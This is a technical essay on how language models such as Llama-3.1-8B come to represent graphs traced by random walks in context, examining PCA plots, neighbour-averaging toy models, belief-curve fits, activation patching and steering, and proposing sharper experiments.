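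In the ablations on ordinary text and few-shot tasks, removing larger shares of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the conventional one. If the copying account is right, they should also lose more accuracy on the grid, so they would be good subjects for a version of Arditi's experiment. Kapl and colleagues did not ablate heads during graph tracing. They also trained only one model of each kind at each size, so differences between their graph-tracing curves could partly reflect chance in training.

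## How averaging over neighbours draws the graph

Removing the previous-token heads made the grid disappear from Llama's activations, so those heads help build it. Each head looks only one position back, and the token there doesn't show where a word lies on the whole grid. Averaging each word's vector with those of its neighbours can still produce a map, because it strengthens the broad differences across the graph and weakens the local ones.

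### Drawing a graph from its smoothest patterns

Suppose every node of a graph has a number, and call the whole set of numbers a pattern. A pattern is smooth if neighbours have similar numbers. The Dirichlet energy measures this, and for a single pattern *x* it can be written as

*E*(*x*) = 2 *x*ᵀ*Lx*

Here *L* is the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for every pair of neighbours, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a pattern by *L* replaces each node's number with the sum of its differences from the neighbours' numbers.

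The smoothest pattern gives every node the same number and has zero energy. The next, *z*⁽²⁾, has the lowest energy among patterns at right angles to the first, with its sum of squares fixed at one to keep it from shrinking to zero. The third, *z*⁽³⁾, is the smoothest pattern at right angles to both, and so on. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the Laplacian, so *L* rescales each one without changing its shape. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) applies the same mathematics to graphs whose edges are attention weights, and treats the eigenvectors as the graph's Fourier modes, from low frequency (smooth) to high (sharp).

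A spectral embedding uses *z*⁽²⁾ and *z*⁽³⁾ as coordinates for drawing the graph. On a 4×4 grid, one of them can increase from the left column to the right column and the other from the bottom row to the top row, so the drawing is a grid.

### What minimising the energy would produce

Park and colleagues prove that if a model's representations minimise the Dirichlet energy without collapsing, their principal components are the spectral embedding. The proof splits the words' vectors into patterns *u*₁, *u*₂, …, each with its own direction in activation space and a size *σ*ₖ. The total energy is then

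*E* = Σₖ *σ*ₖ² *E*(*u*ₖ)

To rule out collapse, the theorem requires the first few sizes to be at least *ε*₁ > *ε*₂ > … > 0. The optimal arrangement makes every size as small as allowed and gives the largest size to the smoothest pattern, the second largest to the next smoothest, and so on. The smoothest pattern is the constant one, which PCA removes by subtracting the mean of the vectors, so the first two components are *z*⁽²⁾ and *z*⁽³⁾.

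To check this on Llama, they measured the cosine between each principal component and the pattern the theorem predicts (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated):

| Graph | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 | 0.755 |

Squaring a cosine gives the share of the component that lies along the predicted pattern. This share is about 90% for the grid and 56% for the hexagonal lattice. Two random patterns over 30 words typically have a cosine of about 0.15, so even the lattice matches far better than chance. The ring figures come from layer 10, which Park and colleagues chose because the ring is visible there.

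The theorem runs in one direction only. Energy minimisation would produce these components, but finding them doesn't show that the model minimises anything.

### Sixteen random vectors and one round of mixing

Arditi describes a much simpler process with the same result in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Over many visits to "apple", each of its neighbours precedes it about equally often. If a previous-token head adds the preceding word's vector to the current word's vector, the average activation for "apple" is roughly its own vector plus the mean of its neighbours' vectors.

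To test whether averaging over neighbours is enough to produce the grid, Arditi gave each of the 16 grid positions a random vector with 4,096 entries. PCA of these vectors showed a shapeless cloud. He then added the mean of the neighbours' vectors to each position's vector, once, and PCA showed a clear 4×4 grid. This toy model has no training, prediction task or search for a structure.

The reason is easiest to see on a ring of eight nodes. Its eigenvectors are waves. A pattern with *k* waves has the value cos(2π*kj*/8) at node *j*, and for *k* = 1, 2 and 3 there is also a sine version, shifted by a quarter of a wave. The average of the two neighbours' values is

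½ [cos(2π*k*(*j* − 1)/8) + cos(2π*k*(*j* + 1)/8)] = cos(2π*k*/8) × cos(2π*kj*/8)

So the neighbour average is the same wave multiplied by cos(2π*k*/8), and adding it to the original wave multiplies that wave by 1 + cos(2π*k*/8). With one wave around the ring, neighbours have similar values and reinforce each other, but with four waves the values alternate between 1 and −1, so adding the neighbour average to each node's value gives zero.

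Random vectors with thousands of entries have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another, so before mixing, all eight patterns have about the same variance. Setting that variance to 1, mixing changes it as follows:

| Waves (*k*) | Number of patterns | Multiplier | Variance of each | Share after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | removed |
| 1 | 2 | 1.71 | 2.91 | 73% |
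| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 2% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

After centring, a cosine and a sine that each go once around the ring together account for 73% of the variance, up from 29% before mixing. Their values at the eight nodes are the coordinates of eight points on a circle. They are the first two principal components, so a PCA plot shows the ring.

Mixing also lowers the energy. If we divide it by the total over all pairs of nodes, as Lepori and colleagues do, it falls from 0.29 to 0.125. The lowest possible value is 0.073.

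In the same calculation for the 4×4 grid, the first two components explain about 37% of the variance, compared with 13% before mixing. The calculation also reproduces the narrow edges of Llama's grid. In the toy model, a corner word lies about 80% as far from the vertical centre line as the other words in its outer column. Mixing pulls the corners inwards more strongly because half of a corner's neighbours are in the next column in, compared with a third for the words between the corners.

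Neighbour mixing also explains why jackransome found the grid in a very different plane after rearranging the same words on it. Each direction of the plane is a sum of the words' own vectors, weighted by their positions on the grid, so rearranging the words changes the sum. If the model had a reusable set of map coordinates, we would expect the plane to stay the same.

He also found a graph whose plot looked like the projection of a three-dimensional shape, and suggested that the model uses as many dimensions as suit the graph. Neighbour mixing alone would produce this effect. On a cube, for example, three patterns are equally smooth, and together they hold 80% of the variance after one round of mixing.

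### Where the toy model is too simple

Arditi points out that a real head adds only a small part of the previous word's vector, because it first passes the vector through a low-rank matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head can carry at most 128 of the vector's 4,096 dimensions. If one head copied 128 dimensions of a random vector unchanged, the variance of the one-wave patterns on the eight-node ring would grow by only about 6%, whereas the toy model nearly triples it. A larger increase would require several heads working together, or a head that amplifies what it copies.

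The direction of the copied vector also matters, because PCA draws a ring only if that vector partly overlaps with the word's own. If the two are equally long, an average cosine of about 0.15 is enough. In Edelman and colleagues' two-layer construction, the previous-token head writes the preceding symbol into a separate block so that it can't interfere with the current symbol. On a ring of eight, the variance of pattern *k* would then be 1 + cos²(2π*k*/8). The alternating pattern would come first with a variance of 2, followed by a four-way tie at 1.5, so PCA would not draw a ring.

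Llama's activations show some evidence of such an overlap. Arditi plotted each activation from the last 200 positions of a 1,400-word walk in the plane where the averages form the grid. The activation for "math" tended to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane" when the preceding word was "plane", and between those for "math" and "egg" when it was "egg". Adding part of the preceding word's vector would produce this pattern, although he judged it from a plot and did not measure the size of the effect.

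One round of mixing also works less well on larger graphs. On a ring of 30 words, it would give the one-wave patterns 19% of the variance and the two-wave patterns 18%, so small chance overlaps between the word vectors could blur them. Similarly close shares may partly explain the weaker match on the 30-word hexagonal lattice. More rounds would separate the patterns. On the ring of eight, the one-wave share rises from 73% after one round to 89% after two and about 99% after four. A transformer can repeat the mixing across its many layers. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) compares this kind of averaging to heat spreading through a graph, which evens out the differences between connected nodes.

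### Convergence over context and over layers

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) presents a theory of deep transformers based on repeated mixing. Yang and Tanaka also co-wrote the original graph-tracing study.

In a real transformer, the attention weights depend on the activations, which in turn depend on the attention in earlier layers. The theory avoids this difficulty by taking the attention weights as given. It assumes that each layer divides its attention among four targets:

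- earlier occurrences of the current word
- occurrences of its neighbours on the graph
- all words in the context
- the first token, where attention heads often put weight they don't otherwise use

In each of the first three, a word receives attention roughly in proportion to how often it has occurred. An MLP between attention layers can transform each vector separately, as long as it doesn't amplify the rough patterns enough to undo the smoothing.

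The first theorem concerns context length. At first, the vectors for different occurrences of a word can differ, because they have different contexts to draw on. The theorem shows that they approach a single vector per word, and that at position *k* the remaining difference is at most a constant divided by √*k*. A context four times as long therefore halves this bound. Attention to neighbours turns the vectors *z* into

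*z*′ₓ = Σ *π*ᵧ*z*ᵧ / Σ *π*ᵧ

where both sums run over the neighbours *y* of word *x*, and *π*ᵧ is the share of the walk spent at *y*. This is the toy model's neighbour average, except that common neighbours count for more.

In their second theorem, Yang and colleagues prove that the ratio of rough to smooth patterns goes to zero as first the context and then the number of layers grows without limit. Attention to all words and to the first token adds the same vector to every word, so it can't affect the differences between them. The remaining attention mixes each word with its neighbours, which weakens rough patterns relative to smooth ones at every layer. A residual connection, which carries each word's own vector forward unchanged, slows this weakening but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

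This could explain why the energy falls without reaching zero. The rough patterns fade, but the smooth ones remain and still have some energy. The fading could also explain why words lose their usual meanings, because many of the differences between those meanings are rough patterns on the new graph.

The days-of-the-week experiment shows how far a real model can be from this limit. Suppose the new ring joined days that are two apart in the calendar, so that the calendar circle made two full waves around it. One full round of mixing would multiply the calendar circle by 0.78 and the new ring's coordinates by 1.62, more than doubling the new ring's size relative to the calendar circle. Yet after layer 21 the ordinary week still occupied the first two components in Llama. Either the mixing is much weaker than in the toy model or the calendar circle is much larger to begin with.

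### How well the theory fits Llama

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B. At positions 2,360 to 2,560 of a walk on a grid, the first two principal components looked much like the predicted patterns, including the narrow edges. Park and colleagues had attributed that distortion to the inner words' higher frequency. Yang and colleagues largely refine that explanation by attributing the distortion to the frequency weights in the neighbour average. However, the toy model produces narrow edges even when all neighbours have equal weight, so unequal weights aren't necessary.

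They also tracked the energy through the layers, rescaling the activations to the same overall size at each layer. The total energy fell while the energy in the two smoothest patterns rose, as the theory predicts. Together, these changes are better evidence than a falling total alone, because they show which differences between words the layers preserve.

The assumptions about attention have weaker support. The same word, its graph neighbours and the first token together received more than 72% of Llama's attention weight, but this total doesn't show how much went to neighbours. Attention spread evenly over a walk on a 4×4 grid would already put about 28% on the same word and its neighbours.

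The theory also assumes that attention to neighbours is spread over all of them, but a previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on one. The heads Arditi found necessary for the grid therefore don't satisfy this assumption individually. His plot of single activations also conflicts with the first theorem, in which each word has one vector. After more than 1,200 words, activations for the same word still formed separate clusters depending on the previous word. The averages can still form a grid, but part of the averaging then happens in the researcher's analysis.

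In the last test, the walk had a 1% chance of jumping to a random word at each step. Such jumps are not smooth on the graph, so the theory predicts that the model will filter them out. The jumps continued at a steady rate in the input, but the model gradually stopped predicting invalid transitions, and with enough context its accuracy was effectively 100%.

This result doesn't favour smoothing over copying. After 100 visits to an inner word of the grid, a model that counts transitions would have seen about 25 moves to each neighbour and usually no more than one to any particular wrong word, so its top prediction would be valid too. In addition, the test measures predictions, but the theorems are about representations and don't specify how a model would predict from them.

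### Why the grid appears late

Arditi raises the main objection to his own explanation, which is that the grid becomes clear only after hundreds of words. Previous-token heads work from the beginning of the sequence, so the grid should appear early if neighbour mixing fully explained it.

Park and colleagues average about 50 activations per word whether the context has 200 words or 1,400, so a shortage of early activations can't explain the delay. If the heads added the same amount of the preceding word throughout the context, and nothing else changed, the plots should look equally grid-like at both lengths.

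Arditi suggests that Yang and colleagues' theory may give a more complete account. The theory's bound on the differences between occurrences of a word shrinks by a factor of about 2.6 between 200 and 1,400 words, which is at least consistent with a gradual sharpening. But the theory takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain when or how heads come to attend to neighbours.

Induction heads could supply some of the missing growth. When they copy the words that followed "apple" earlier, they also add its neighbours to the activation for "apple", and they have more to copy as the walk continues. But the grid remained after the top 32 induction heads were removed, so this copying can't be its main source unless other heads do it too.

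Alternatively, the mixing may be present early but hidden by other differences between the words. In the toy model, all words start out equally different. Some real words are closer in meaning than others, and these differences could dominate the first two components until the model gives them less weight. This explanation fits the fact that the energy, which covers every component, reached its minimum well before the grid was recognisable.

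The structure-inference account naturally explains the delay, since a model would need time to gather evidence about the edges. But neither this account nor a theory of steady convergence easily explains why, in some of the models that Lepori and colleagues tested, the structure formed early and then degraded as more evidence arrived.

A direct test would measure how strongly individual activations reflect the preceding word at different context lengths. If the preceding word's contribution stayed constant while the grid became clearer, and the other differences between words did not shrink, something besides previous-token heads would have to be building the grid.

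### What a PCA plot can show

When a PCA plot shows a grid, the largest differences between the words' average activations vary smoothly over the graph. Copying would produce this as a side effect of its first step, at least if the copied information overlaps with the word's own vector. The plot is therefore not evidence that the model has or uses a map.

The same reasoning applies to representations learned in training. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) studies words such as the months, whose probability of occurring together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. It proves that this symmetry alone gives their embeddings wave-shaped principal components. A circle of months can therefore come from statistics about pairs of words, just as the grid can come from pairs of neighbours.

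The toy model also does not rule out that the grid is useful to Llama. Averaging makes the representations of words with shared neighbours more alike, so when predicting what follows one word, later layers could copy what followed a similar word. A model could also infer the graph by this kind of averaging.

A plot without a grid would be just as hard to interpret. A model that stored each word's neighbours in a separate part of its activations could have complete information about the ring of eight, yet the first component would show only an alternating pattern.

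A plot would be evidence that the model infers the structure if it showed something that averaging over the observed transitions could not produce. For example, two words that are adjacent in the graph might lie closer together than averaging predicts, even though the walk had never moved between them.

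## Two competing graphs in one context: activation patching and steering

Neighbour mixing can explain why one graph appears in a plot of Llama's activations. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, a workshop preprint from May 2026, Kowalyshyn and colleagues set a harder problem by putting two graphs in the same context. Llama-3.1-8B reads interleaved random walks from a 4×4 grid and a 16-node ring, and a mixture ratio sets how much of the context comes from each. The two graphs can use the same words, so "apple" may have different neighbours on the grid and the ring.

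They report that the model represents both graphs at once, and that changing the activations that distinguish the graphs changes its predictions. They think this would be hard to explain by transition copying alone. They conclude that the results best fit a dual mechanism, in which structure inference and induction circuits operate in parallel.

The objections below are inferences from the study's design and reported numbers, not points taken from a published critique. Most would need a further experiment to confirm.

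### A learning curve from persona experiments

Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe Llama's rising accuracy as a change of belief, using a curve from an earlier study of personas. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) introduced the curve to describe how a language model takes on a persona. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions about whether it would say a certain statement, each with the answer that someone with the persona, such as a narcissist, would give. They measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit the persona.

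They treat this probability, *p*, as the model's belief in the persona and work with its log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). By Bayes' rule, the log odds are the sum of a prior term and an evidence term. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. Language models learn from long prompts more slowly than that, so the formula raises *N* to a power below one:

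log odds = *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*) + *am*

Here *b* is the model's initial log odds, *γ* is the strength of the evidence, and a larger *α* makes later examples have less effect. The last term represents steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. Bigelow and colleagues calculate this vector by averaging the activations for answers that fit the persona and subtracting the average for answers that don't. Adding *m* times the vector shifts the log odds by *am* regardless of the prompt, so they interpret steering as a change to the prior.

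Suppose *b* is −4, *γ* is 1 and *α* is 0.5. The log odds reach zero after 16 examples, because √16 = 4. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds halves the evidence needed, from 4 to 2, so the log odds reach zero after 4 examples.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted this formula's four parameters for each of five personas, then predicted Llama's average behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The "dual nature" in their title refers to prompts and steering as two ways of changing the same belief, not to induction circuits. They leave open how a model updates that belief.

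Kowalyshyn and colleagues adapted the formula to graph tracing:

accuracy = *p*₀ + (*q* − *p*₀) × *σ*(*b* + *γN*^(1−*α*))

*N* is now the number of words read, and *σ* turns log odds into a probability. *p*₀, estimated from contexts of up to 100 tokens, is the model's accuracy before it starts following the graph, and *q* is its accuracy afterwards. A negative *b* represents an initial belief that an arbitrary graph probably doesn't govern the text.

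A model that only copies could produce the same curve. Suppose it combines the transitions it copies from the context with a prior equivalent to ten earlier occurrences of the current word, each followed by an invalid word. After *m* visits to that word, it gives valid neighbours a total probability of *m*/(*m* + 10). On a 16-word graph, a walk of *N* words visits each word *N*/16 times on average. The table compares this model with the belief curve for *α* = 0.95, *γ* = 15.1 and *b* = −19.5, with *p*₀ = 0 and *q* = 1 for simplicity.

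| Words read | Copying model | Belief curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 24% |
| 160 | 50% | 49% |
| 400 | 71% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 86% |
| 1,400 | 90% | 90% |

The values of *α*, *γ* and *b* are within the limits Kowalyshyn and colleagues allowed in their fits. The copying model has no belief about any graph, so a good fit to the belief curve doesn't show that Llama has such a belief.

### A penalty for complexity

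For contexts with two graphs, Kowalyshyn and colleagues add a preference for simple structures. Each graph's intercept *b* falls by *λ* for every bit in the graph's description. The grid takes 96 bits for its 24 edges and the ring takes 64 bits for its 16, or four bits per edge. A positive *λ* means that the model starts with less belief in the grid than in the ring. They say that a negative *λ* would falsify the hypothesis.

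With only two graphs, this test is very weak. The two intercepts are

*b*(grid) = *b*₀ − 96*λ*
*b*(ring) = *b*₀ − 64*λ*

and subtracting one from the other gives *λ* = (*b*(ring) − *b*(grid))/32. If the intercepts are −6 and −4, for instance, then *λ* = 0.0625 and *b*₀ = 0 reproduce them exactly. Some pair of values would do so for any two intercepts. The fit can therefore show which graph has the lower intercept, but it provides no evidence that complexity is the reason.

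Repetition would be an equally good explanation. The grid has 48 directed transitions and the ring has 32, so showing every transition equally often takes 1.5 times as many steps on the grid. The grid's description is also 1.5 times as long, because the number of steps and the description length both depend only on the number of edges. A model that copies a transition only after it has appeared several times would learn the ring sooner and seem to penalise complexity.

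Kowalyshyn and colleagues also report that, for graphs that share words, the fitted *b*₀ reached −15, the lowest value they allowed. They warn that this may have made the estimated gap between the graphs too small.

A better experiment would compare the grid with a randomly rewired version in which every word keeps its number of neighbours. Both graphs would have 24 edges, so a model that copies transitions should learn them at about the same rate. But only the grid has a regular pattern that allows a short description, so a model biased towards simple structures should learn the grid sooner.

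### Both graphs in the principal components

Kowalyshyn and colleagues next applied PCA to the words' class-mean activations at layer 26. When the context contained equal amounts of both walks, some components showed the grid and others showed the ring. They describe these as orthogonal subspaces and argue that purely local copying could not easily produce them.

Principal components are always orthogonal, so two graphs that appear in different components are in orthogonal subspaces whatever the model is doing. The separation of the graphs into different components does need an explanation, because the same components could have mixed the two.

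Neighbour mixing can sometimes keep two graphs separate in this way. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* uses a toy model in which each word has a random vector and receives the average vector of the words that precede it. For example, sixteen words numbered 0 to 15 can be placed on two rings. Ring A joins consecutive words, and ring B joins words three apart (0–3–6–9 and so on). If half of the context comes from each ring, the preceding word is a neighbour on ring A half the time and on ring B the other half.

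As on the single ring of eight, mixing leaves every wave's shape unchanged and only rescales it. A wave that goes *k* times around ring A gets the multiplier

1 + ½cos(2π*k*/16) + ½cos(2π × 3*k*/16)

| Waves around ring A (*k*) | Multiplier | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 34% |
| 2 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 7% |
| 4 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1.27 | 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 12.5% |
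| 7 | 0.35 | 2% |
| 8 | 0 | 0% |

The waves with *k* = 1 have the most variance, so the first two principal components show ring A. The third and fourth are the waves with *k* = 5. A step along ring B is three steps along ring A, which moves a *k* = 5 wave through 15/16 of a full turn. This is the same as 1/16 of a turn backwards, so neighbours on ring B lie next to each other and a plot of these two components shows ring B. The toy model produces both rings even though it only averages over preceding words.

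The example works neatly because the two rings' smoothest patterns are exactly at right angles. If a grid and a ring share sixteen words in unrelated arrangements, their smoothest patterns typically have a cosine of about 0.26, and neighbour mixing would probably blur them somewhat. If each graph has its own words, the patterns are always at right angles, because a pattern on the grid's words is zero on all the ring's words.

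We would also expect separate planes because jackransome found that the plane changes when the same words are rearranged on the grid. A fairer test of the mixed contexts would apply neighbour mixing to random vectors, using the actual walks, and run the same PCA on the results. We would need another explanation only if Llama's activations showed a cleaner separation than the mixed random vectors.

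The study's energy measurements don't strengthen the argument from the plots. Kowalyshyn and colleagues define a lower normalised Dirichlet energy as a better match with the graph, but the reported value rises from 0.785 to 0.828. This doesn't necessarily contradict the plots, because a graph can be clear in two components while the energy reflects all of them.

### Moving an activation from one context to another

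Kowalyshyn and colleagues also used activation patching, because plots can't show whether the model uses what they display. Each trial has two contexts of 1,400 words, one from the grid and one from the ring. The "clean" context comes from the graph whose influence they want to transfer, and the "corrupt" context comes from the other. Both contexts end at the same word. To make a walk end at a chosen word, they start it there and reverse it, which is possible because edges run both ways.

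They run the model on the corrupt context and, after one layer, replace the residual stream vector at the final position with the one from the clean run. This patch replaces all 4,096 entries, whereas Park and colleagues changed two or three directions of an activation.

The score, Δ, measures how far the model's outputs favour neighbours on one graph over neighbours on the other. The normalised effect is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

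effect = (Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupt)) / (Δ(clean) − Δ(corrupt))

For example, if Δ is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupt run and 4.6 after patching, the effect is 8.6/10 = 0.86. An effect of 0 means the patch left Δ unchanged, and 1 means it brought Δ to its clean-run value.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues patched eight layers between 14 and 30 in 200 pairs of contexts. They separately scored "held-out" edges, which lead from the final word to neighbours on the clean graph but never appear in the corrupt context in either direction. A positive held-out contrast means the patched model favours those neighbours.

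| Patched layer | Normalised effect | Held-out contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The standard errors of the normalised effects are at most 0.013, too small for noise to explain the rise through the layers. A single vector in the middle of the network already contains much of the information that distinguishes a grid context from a ring context. In late layers, patching a single vector transfers the preference for the clean graph almost completely, even for edges that never appeared in the corrupt context.

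The result at layer 30 would be much the same for any mechanism. The software numbers Llama's 32 layers from 0, so only one layer is left after layer 30. The vector at the final position after the last layer fully determines the prediction, so patching it would give an effect of exactly 1 even in a model that only copies. The effect has to approach 1 as the patch gets closer to the output.

A more serious problem is that the held-out edges are absent only from the corrupt context. The clean run has crossed each of them about 29 times on average if it is a grid walk, or about 44 times if it is a ring walk. Suppose "bird" is a neighbour of "apple" on the grid but not on the ring. By a late layer at "apple", the grid run's induction heads may already have copied "bird" into the residual stream. The patch would then carry that copied answer into the ring context, where "apple bird" never appeared,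 and "bird" would get a high score even if the model had no map of the grid.

The pattern across layers is also compatible with copying. A patch at layer 16 replaces the vector at the final position, but the earlier positions still contain the corrupt walk. Induction heads in later layers would find "apple" there and add its neighbours on the wrong graph, which could explain why the held-out contrast is still strongly negative at layer 16. A later patch contains more of the copied answer, and fewer heads remain after it to add the wrong neighbours. A model that reads a map gradually over many layers could produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't favour either account.

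### Steering from one graph towards the other

Patching transfers everything in a vector, including any answer specific to the current word. Steering is more selective because it uses a single vector for many contexts. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged activations over 1,000 contexts for each graph and subtracted the ring average from the grid average. They then added multiples of the difference at layers 20 to 28 in 500 new pairs of contexts.

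For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length and vectors calculated after shuffling the "grid" and "ring" labels. The table gives the average normalised effects for the direction in which steering worked better.

| Strength | Grid-minus-ring vector | Random vector | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
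| 2 | 0.180 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |

The controls have effects close to zero, so the steering effect doesn't come from disturbing the activations in general. At positive strengths, the steering effect is almost exactly proportional to the strength, as the belief formula predicts for a shift in the log odds. This supports the formula only weakly, because the residual stream is a sum and a vector added near the output often has a roughly proportional effect.

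Steering closes less than half of the gap and has difficulty moving the scores of individual held-out edges. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains both a general grid-versus-ring direction and information about particular edges or contexts, and that only patching transfers the latter. This is a reasonable explanation of the difference between the two methods, but it leaves open what the general direction represents.

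Adding the same vector to every word's activation leaves the distances between the activations unchanged, so it doesn't rearrange a ring into a grid. The vector therefore can't be the map itself. At most, it could signal which kind of graph the model is reading.

The steering vector might instead encode word frequency. A grid walk spends 8.3% of its time at each inner word, 6.25% at each side word and 4.2% at each corner word, while a ring walk spends 6.25% at every word. Late-layer activations partly encode the model's predictions, and averaged over many contexts these roughly reflect how often the walk visits each word. Subtracting the ring average from the grid average would leave a vector that makes the grid's inner words more likely and its corner words less likely.

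This requires the words to keep the same places across contexts. If every context had a new arrangement, each word would be in the middle of the grid about as often as in a corner, and the differences would cancel. Kowalyshyn and colleagues kept the training and evaluation contexts separate, but new walks on the same arrangement would also count as separate contexts.

A frequency vector could help only at inner words. An inner word has two inner neighbours and two side neighbours, so favouring inner words raises its neighbours' average score. A side word has one inner, one side and one corner neighbour, so the boost to the inner neighbour cancels the penalty on the corner neighbour. A corner word has two side neighbours, whose scores the vector doesn't change. If steering works equally well at all sixteen words, frequency can't be the main explanation. The existing data should be enough to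 check this.

The vector could also encode how many words might come next. A word always has two possible successors on the ring but up to four on the grid, so predictions on the grid are less certain on average. Adding the vector to a ring context may only make the model less sure of a word's neighbours on the ring. That would move the score towards the grid without adding any information about the grid's edges.

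The size of the effect allows for this possibility. Suppose the two unsteered runs have equally strong preferences in opposite directions, for example Δ = 5 and Δ = −5. Removing the preference gives Δ = 0 and a normalised effect of 0.5. The average effect at steering strength 5 is 0.449, so steering may have weakened the preference for one graph without creating a preference for the other. Less certainty would also help explain why predictions on the held-out edges are hard to shift. It would help explain why steering is weaker in the reverse direction too, since making a model more certain in a grid context would not by itself lead it to predict the ring's neighbours.

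Bigelow and colleagues saw a related effect in their persona experiments. When they added too large a multiple of the steering vector, their formula no longer predicted the model's answers, which approached an even split between "yes" and "no" even after many examples. Researchers who find a large normalised effect should therefore check that the correct words have gained probability.

The existing controls can't rule out frequency or uncertainty as explanations. Shuffling the labels mixes grid and ring contexts in both averages, which removes every difference between the averages, including any in frequency or uncertainty. One could isolate frequency by calculating a steering vector from the same contexts after shuffling the words within each one. The shuffled contexts would have the same word counts but would no longer follow either graph. If this vector worked nearly as well as the original,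 the original would probably not depend on the graph's structure.

Choosing different graphs would remove both problems. One could be a 4×4 torus (a grid whose opposite sides are joined), one of the graphs in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. The other could be a ring of sixteen words with extra edges between words two places apart. Every word in both graphs has four neighbours, so all words are equally common and every prediction has the same number of valid answers. Both graphs also have 32 edges, so repetition would not favour either.

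### A patching test without copied answers

To test for structure inference, the edge in question has to be missing from the clean context as well as the corrupt one. The two contexts should also match in everything that a copying model could use. A small change to the standard grid would achieve both. The clean context uses this arrangement:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
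| car | egg | sun | box |
| plane | apple | milk | math |
| rock | house | code | phone |
| opera | mango | sand | bird |

The corrupt context uses the same grid with "milk" and "sand" swapped. In both contexts, the walk ends at "apple" and never moves between "apple" and the word to its right. The score is how much the model favours "milk" over "sand" as the next word. A model that has inferred a complete grid should favour "milk" in the clean context and "sand" in the corrupt one.

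In both contexts, "apple" is followed only by "egg", "plane" and "house". A circuit that only copies observed transitions therefore cannot put "milk" or "sand" into the residual stream as the answer, however late the patch. Any ordinary association between "apple" and "milk" affects both runs equally.

The position in the bottom row is also a good comparison for the position next to "apple". With one edge withheld, "milk" and "sand" each have three observed neighbours, so they occur equally often. Each is three steps from "apple" along the observed edges, by two routes. In the clean context, the routes to "milk" go through "egg" and "sun" or through "house" and "code", and the routes to "sand" go through "house" and then "mango" or "code". Loose copying from words near "apple" should therefore not strongly favour either word.

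The experimenter would first check the unpatched runs. If Llama doesn't favour "milk" in the clean context and "sand" in the corrupt one, there is no difference for a patch to transfer. This could happen because the context is also consistent with a grid that has a gap next to "apple". If Llama does favour the right word in each context, the experimenter would patch the final activation from the clean run into the corrupt run. A switch from "sand" to "milk" would mean that the activation carried information about where "apple" is on the grid, which the model could not have obtained by copying what followed "apple".

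## Hidden nodes and transitions never shown

On an ordinary grid, a move that a long walk never makes may not exist, so a model's failure to predict it reveals little about whether the model has inferred the structure. The latent grid of Hosseini and colleagues, where each node stands for four words, largely avoids this problem. It has 768 valid word pairs, and about 7% of them never appear in 2,048 tokens by chance alone. One missing pair is therefore weak evidence against an edge, and a model that has inferred the hidden grid should still predict that pair.

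### Testing withheld word pairs

Hosseini and colleagues used the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which has 46 layers and was not trained to follow instructions. They inserted a five-word test walk into each context and recorded the model's predictions along it. The test walk came within the first 64 tokens in the short condition and within the last 64 of up to 2,048 in the long condition. A third condition also used long contexts, but the researchers removed all moves between certain words on adjacent nodes from the rest of the context and put those moves in the test walk. Each condition had 200 contexts.

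They measured the gap in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, between words on neighbouring nodes and words on other nodes. The table gives the change in this gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | *d* |
|---|---|
| Long context against short | 2.7 |
| Long context with withheld pairs against short | 2.2 |
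| Long context against long context with withheld pairs | 0.78 |

The model separates neighbours from non-neighbours much better after a long context, even on moves it has never seen. It does better still when it has seen the exact pair, which suggests that recall also contributes.

These effect sizes show how consistently the gap grows, but not how much probability the model assigns to the withheld word. A *d* of 2.2 could occur even if that probability rose only from 0.01% to 1%. Hosseini and colleagues don't report accuracy or probability for the withheld words.

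More seriously, the scoring may not show whether the model learned the withheld transition. Success means a higher combined logit for all neighbours than for all non-neighbours, and the paper describes no separate score for the withheld word. A word on an inner node has 16 valid successors. If the walk leaves out one of them, exact copying can still raise the logits of the other 15, and the combined score will be high even if the withheld word's logit has not risen. The result rules out exact copying as the whole explanation only if the withheld words' logits rose relative to those of the non-neighbours.

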